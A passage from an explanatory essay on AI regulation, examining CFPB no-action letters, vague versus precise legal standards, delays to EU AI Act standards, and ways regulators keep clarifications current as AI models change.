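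Some in the lending industry had hoped that Upstart's letter would explain in more detail what was allowed, according to Manatt's *New From the CFPB*. Other lenders could not have used the letter as a model, because the compliance plan with the details was confidential.

No letter from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done for an AI adopter what the CFPB did for Upstart. The SEC letters on AI that drew most attention concerned shareholder proposals. In January 2024 the staff refused to support Apple's and Disney's plans to leave a union's AI proposals off their shareholder ballots. In November 2025 the staff stopped answering most requests of that kind for the coming proxy season. Utah's contract with Doctronic shows more clearly than any of these letters what a regulator will accept.

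### Can vague law help the applicant?

In Baker and Raskolnikov's model, clearer law usually helps firms because regulators go after the worst offenders. The opposite holds when a firm needs a cautious regulator's approval before it can act. They call a regulator cautious if it rejects any plan that falls short of what it thinks the law requires, probably rejects one that barely passes, and approves one that passes easily.

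Suppose a lender needs permission for its chatbot and proposes that staff read 60% of the conversations. Suppose also that the regulator's chance of approving equals the margin by which the proposal exceeds what it considers necessary. If the regulator is equally likely to want 30% or 70%, the lender has a 15% chance of approval (half of 30%). If the law were vaguer and the regulator were equally likely to want 10% or 90%, the chance would rise to 25%, although the average demand would still be 50%. The lender's chance improves if the regulator is more lenient but doesn't fall if it is stricter, because a regulator that wanted 70% would already have refused.

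The evidence that regulators behave like this comes from Baker and Raskolnikov's conversations with lawyers and former officials. The reasons they give, such as wanting to avoid close calls or later regret, are plausible. But Baker and Raskolnikov's model leaves out delay. A better chance of approval may not make up for a wait like the extra seven months that Stern found for first-of-a-kind medical devices.

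Upstart fits the model badly. It lent for three years without a letter and kept lending after giving the letter up, so it never depended on approval. The bureau can't have been judging how comfortably Upstart's AI model passed the legal test, because it hadn't worked out whether the AI model passed at all. Upstart also asked for clearer law, writing in 2020 that it hoped for more certainty about AI models generally.

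Even so, Upstart gained from vagueness in another way. Under the bureau's 2016 policy, a firm could get a letter only where there was "substantial uncertainty" about the law. If the law had been clear, Upstart could not have gotten a letter, and its rivals would have been in just as good a legal position. A company that holds the only letter in its market has a reason not to want general guidance soon, and its rivals have a reason to hold back from using AI.

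Cautious approval also worsens the split. The regulator reassures firms whose plans are already more careful than necessary, and the letter then commits them in writing to that level of care. A lender might get a letter if its staff read every message, but might not if they read a sensible 20%.

### Who gets an answer

A no-action letter offers little to careless lenders, as the two made-up lenders show. A safe harbour at the best level of risk was worth £11,400 to the closely supervised lender and £3,000 to the other, but a letter doesn't stop customers or other authorities from suing. If those lawsuits make up half of each lender's expected liability, the gains fall to about £5,200 and £500. Hardly any lender would do the work a letter involves for £500. Upstart's first application ran to 14 pages, a partner at the large law firm Paul Hastings received the reply, and quarterly reports followed.

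The CFPB's programme attracted few applicants even when it was open, and Banking Dive describes the bureau's sandbox as seldom used. Recipients included Upstart, Bank of America and a trade group for large banks. The bureau evidently worried about applicants' connections too, because its 2025 policy generally barred applications from former CFPB lawyers acting as outside counsel.

Some forms of advance guidance are cheaper. The US tax authority charges most companies around $40,000 for a private ruling but gives small taxpayers a steep discount. Many state bars run free telephone lines where lawyers can ask about their own planned conduct. The employment lawyer with 300 pages of medical records could get an informal view this way within days, without hiring anyone. The answer wouldn't bind a disciplinary committee, but asking would help the lawyer show good faith.

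Regulators would help more firms by publishing the substance of their answers than by lowering the fee. A credit union that wanted to copy Upstart could read that the CFPB had no objection, but not which tests Upstart had agreed to run or what results would have worried the bureau.

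## How long does a clarification last when AI changes every few months?

Upstart's no-action letter ended early because the company wanted to change its model sooner than the CFPB could review the change. Any clarification describes AI as it was at the time of writing, so some regulators conclude that they should include as little detail as possible.

### The case for leaving standards vague

The FCA defends this position most firmly. In the announcement of the Mills Review, FCA chair Ashley Alder called the focus on principles and outcomes "critical" to keeping pace with AI. A month earlier, Rathi had said that legislation "will never keep up", though he accepted that some areas still need detailed rules. He has also pointed out that the law on "buy now, pay later" loans took about six years to come into force, according to Corporate Adviser. A change of government accounts for part of that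 delay. The FCA can make its own rules faster, but it must by law consult the industry on each one, which can often take several months, according to City AM's *FCA chief*.

The FCA is judging its own work here. A duty to deliver good outcomes doesn't go out of date when technology changes, because it doesn't mention any technology, but firms may still not know what it requires of their latest system.

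Kaplow offers a better defence, arguing that a rule is worth writing only if the same question comes up often enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that each lender spends £20,000 on advice about what "adequate oversight" of a chatbot means, and that a rule would cut this to £2,000. If the rule costs the regulator £360,000 to write, the savings of 20 lenders would cover it. If five lenders launch chatbots each month, that takes four months.

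Now suppose that the rule takes five months to write and fits only the kind of model in use when the work began, and that models change every six months. The rule is useful for one month, saves five lenders a total of £90,000 and loses money overall. A rule that every customer must have at least £60 a week left after essential bills would not depend on the model. If it saved each lender the same amount and lasted three years, it would save 180 lenders a total of £3.24 million.

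Kaplow's argument supports vague standards only where the right answer changes with the technology. Every lender faces the question of how closely to check a chatbot, so the question isn't rare, but the right answer may change.

Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci argue that a vague standard uses what firms know about themselves, and their argument doesn't depend on how often a situation recurs. In their model, when people guess the requirement from their own costs, the total cost of accidents and precautions keeps falling as the law gets vaguer, until it is close to the ideal.

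This works only while people misunderstand the law, and Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci accept that experience might correct them. Rapid change in AI could prolong the misunderstanding, because people have little time to learn what regulators expect of a particular system. But it also outdates firms' knowledge of their own systems, which the vague standard is supposed to draw on. A lender whose supplier replaced the model last week may know no more about the new model's error rate than the FCA does.

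People's guesses about what the law means can also be wrong in harmful ways. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci give the example of a law against "abnormally dangerous" activities, where people who do dangerous things every day will tend to think them normal. People may also persuade themselves that whatever suits them is legal.

Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* that the EU's AI Act needs some uncertainty so that regulators also have time to learn. Under pressure from the Act, firms try out interpretations of its broad requirements. Supervisors and standards bodies collect the results, and the European Commission can then amend the law or add detail. If standards bodies settle the details too early, their standards will not fit new kinds of AI, and the bodies will have to write more.

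This argument is theoretical and doesn't quantify how much uncertainty is enough. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues also warn lawmakers not to use it as an excuse for deliberate vagueness, and keep legal certainty as the long-term aim. The learning can fail, as in their example of a small company that assesses its own recruitment software. The company may come to understand the Act better with each version, but most of what it learns stays inside the company. If it took part in a sandbox, the authority could share the exit report with others. Regulators learn little from vague law unless somebody collects what firms have tried, as the FCA did before it published its examples in October.

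### What a month of doubt costs

Suppose the lender whose system offers bad repayment plans to 5 customers in 100, compared with 8 for its staff, deals with 10,000 customers in arrears a year. Each month that it holds the system back for fear of the law, 25 more customers get a bad plan. Suppose another lender has as many customers in arrears and the same staff error rate, and launches a system that gets 12 in 100 wrong because it thinks the law allows this. About 33 more of its customers then get a bad plan each month. The law's vagueness causes these extra bad plans only if a clear answer would have changed what the lenders did.

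In December 2025 Rathi said that the FCA would not "come after you every time something goes wrong", according to Starling Insights' *Why AI Requires a Different Regulatory Approach* (2025). Such leniency reassures cautious lenders a little, but it also leads careless ones to think they will probably get away with a mistake.

Precise laws can also become outdated. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 without a chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, and Parliament and the member states had to add one before the Act was published in 2024. A requirement for a person to approve each decision could become outdated too. An unnamed European AI company, interviewed for a study of the Act, predicted that AI would soon make better minor decisions than people, while European firms would still be filling in forms to keep a human involved. The company has an interest in saying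 so, but a lender whose system already outperforms its staff would have the same complaint.

### Europe's moving deadline

The AI Act sets broad requirements and leaves the details to technical standards, in an attempt to avoid choosing between vague and precise law. The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026.

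That is 41 months from request to first standard. At the pace Rathi describes, AI would have changed between 7 and 14 times in the meantime. The late standards were one reason Parliament and the member states amended the Act in 2026.

| What the Act requires | Original date | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
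| Duties for high-risk AI inside products that other EU safety law covers | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| At least one sandbox in each country | August 2026 | August 2027 |

The sandboxes, which were meant to help firms understand the Act, are therefore a year late themselves.

*"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) describes how firms planned while they still expected the original dates, based on 15 interviews and a workshop held in September and October 2025, just before the Commission proposed the delay. Doreen Soeder, head of compliance at the medical software company Tiplu, wondered which tasks the company had to do already and which it could postpone. Some firms limited or avoided high-risk AI even when this cost them business. Others deliberately put off complying until there were authorities to enforce the Act. Maria Zerhusen of Empion, which makes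 hiring software, complained that "the ones who play by the rules are the ones who lose out."

The same law produced avoidance in some firms and delay in others. This is about as close as the European evidence comes to showing a split between overcaution and recklessness, but it doesn't establish one. The researchers chose their interviewees to cover different points of view, so the 15 interviews can't show how common either response was. Some interviewees were also describing what other firms did. Postponing work on duties that haven't taken effect is lawful, and it is reckless only if the firm also runs its systems badly in the meantime. The missing authorities created uncertainty about enforcement, which a precise law would not have removed.

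Preparing early was less risky for firms in heavily regulated industries than for start-ups with no compliance department. The German bank N26 told the researchers that the Act's assessment requirements overlapped by roughly 90% with banking rules it already followed.

Interviewees disagreed about whether delaying the duties would help. A legal technology company pointed out that standards finished in August 2026 would be useless for duties beginning the same month. Jürgen Bering, of the civil rights group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, feared that a delay would ease the pressure and lead to the same discussion a year later. He expected firms to get a grace period anyway, because authorities would be short of staff and lenient at first. He added that a formal delay would stop authorities from pursuing even deliberate and serious violations.

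The effect on adopters' investment depends on when they expect an answer. For the lender considering a £1 million system, waiting a year for the regulator's decision was worth £0.85 million, compared with £0.5 million for building at once. If the answer comes 16 months later than that, and the system keeps losing £0.3 million of its value a year, waiting is worth £0.65 million. The lender still waits, but the postponement has cost it £0.2 million, or £12,500 a month. It would build without an answer only if it expected to wait more than about three years.

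Firms that prepared for the August 2026 deadline paid early for work that their rivals put off at no loss, and they may have to redo some of it when the remaining standards appear. Both groups now have reason to wonder whether the December 2027 deadline will also be postponed, so a delay meant to make compliance possible may make the next deadline less effective.

Clancy (2026) notes in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that one duty was not delayed. Since August 2026, banks have had to tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot. Banks don't need a technical standard to understand this duty, and it stays the same when they replace the chatbot's model.

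### Keeping a clarification current

Lawmakers and regulators have several ways to keep a clarification from becoming outdated. These methods differ most in what happens when an adopter or its supplier updates the AI system.

| Device | Effect of an update to the AI system |
|---|---|
| Expiry date | None until the date, when the clarification ends for everybody |
| Scheduled review | None until the review, which may change nothing |
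| Reference to an outside standard | None until the standards body revises its text |
| Condition tied to a model version | The clarification no longer covers the system |
| Advance approval of planned changes | The approval continues if the change was in the plan |
| Published examples | The firm has to judge whether the example still fits |

An expiry date forces lawmakers to review a law. Utah's 2024 AI law was due to lapse after about a year. In 2025 the legislature extended it to July 2027 and narrowed its requirement to tell people when they are dealing with AI. But doubt returns as the expiry date approaches. A safe harbour with four months left gives little assurance to a lender planning a three-year project. A clarification that lasts three years, however, will span six to twelve changes in the technology.

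With a scheduled review, the old text stays in force unless someone acts, which is safer for firms that rely on it but worse if it is wrong. The AI Act requires the Commission to consider once a year whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. But the new bans that took effect in December 2026 came through an amendment that needed the agreement of Parliament and the member states, the same one that postponed the high-risk duties. Even when a review finds a problem on time, changing the law still takes as long as the legislative process.

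A law that refers to an outside standard leaves updates to a body that can move faster, though the EU's experience shows that it may not. If the law names one edition of a framework, firms can keep following advice that the publisher has replaced. Texas law instead refers to the most recent version of the NIST profile for generative AI, so NIST can change the conditions for protection in Texas without a vote there. A firm may then lose its protection because the profile changed, even if its AI system did not. Ohio's data security law deals with this by giving firms a year to catch up.

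By contrast, when conditions are tied to a model version, the regulator knows exactly what it has accepted, but the firm has a reason not to improve its system. The AI Act has a milder form of this problem, because its high-risk duties generally don't apply to systems already on the market until their design changes significantly. Firms also have to know what counts as a new version. One legal technology company asked Hacker and colleagues at what point adapting a general-purpose model for each country would make it a new model and end its grace period. An adopter can't know that this question has come up if its supplier updates the model without telling it.

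A regulator could avoid the argument about versions by tying its acceptance to a result. For example, the lender's clarification might stay in force as long as outsiders find no more than 32 bad plans in a fresh sample of 400 after every update. That is 8%, the same error rate as the lender's staff. A version that gets 5% wrong would almost certainly pass, and one that gets 12% wrong would pass only about one time in a hundred. At ten minutes a plan, the check takes one person nine working days, which would be practical twice a year but not every week.

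Medical device regulation has the most developed way of handling updates. Since December 2022, American law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The plan lists the changes the developer expects to make, the tests each must pass and the likely effect on patients. Once the plan is approved, the developer can make those changes without a new application. The FDA had already accepted such a plan in February 2020 for Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart.

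The plan for a sepsis tool might let the developer retrain it on each hospital's patients, provided it still catches at least 80% of cases in a fixed test. Replacing it with a different kind of model would need a new application. Such plans therefore suit gradual improvement and help much less when a developer wants to switch to a model it didn't foresee when it wrote the plan. The hospital also has work to do, since a change the FDA approved in advance may still alter how many alerts its nurses receive.

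Published examples are the easiest to update, because a regulator can add one without consulting for months. The FCA issued its expectations for AI agents 36 days after its October examples. It last modified its examples page on 1 December, so a copy saved in October may be out of date. But examples don't expire when the technology changes, and nothing forces a regulator to withdraw them. Investment advisers followed the SEC staff's 1986 list of misleading advertising practices for more than thirty years.
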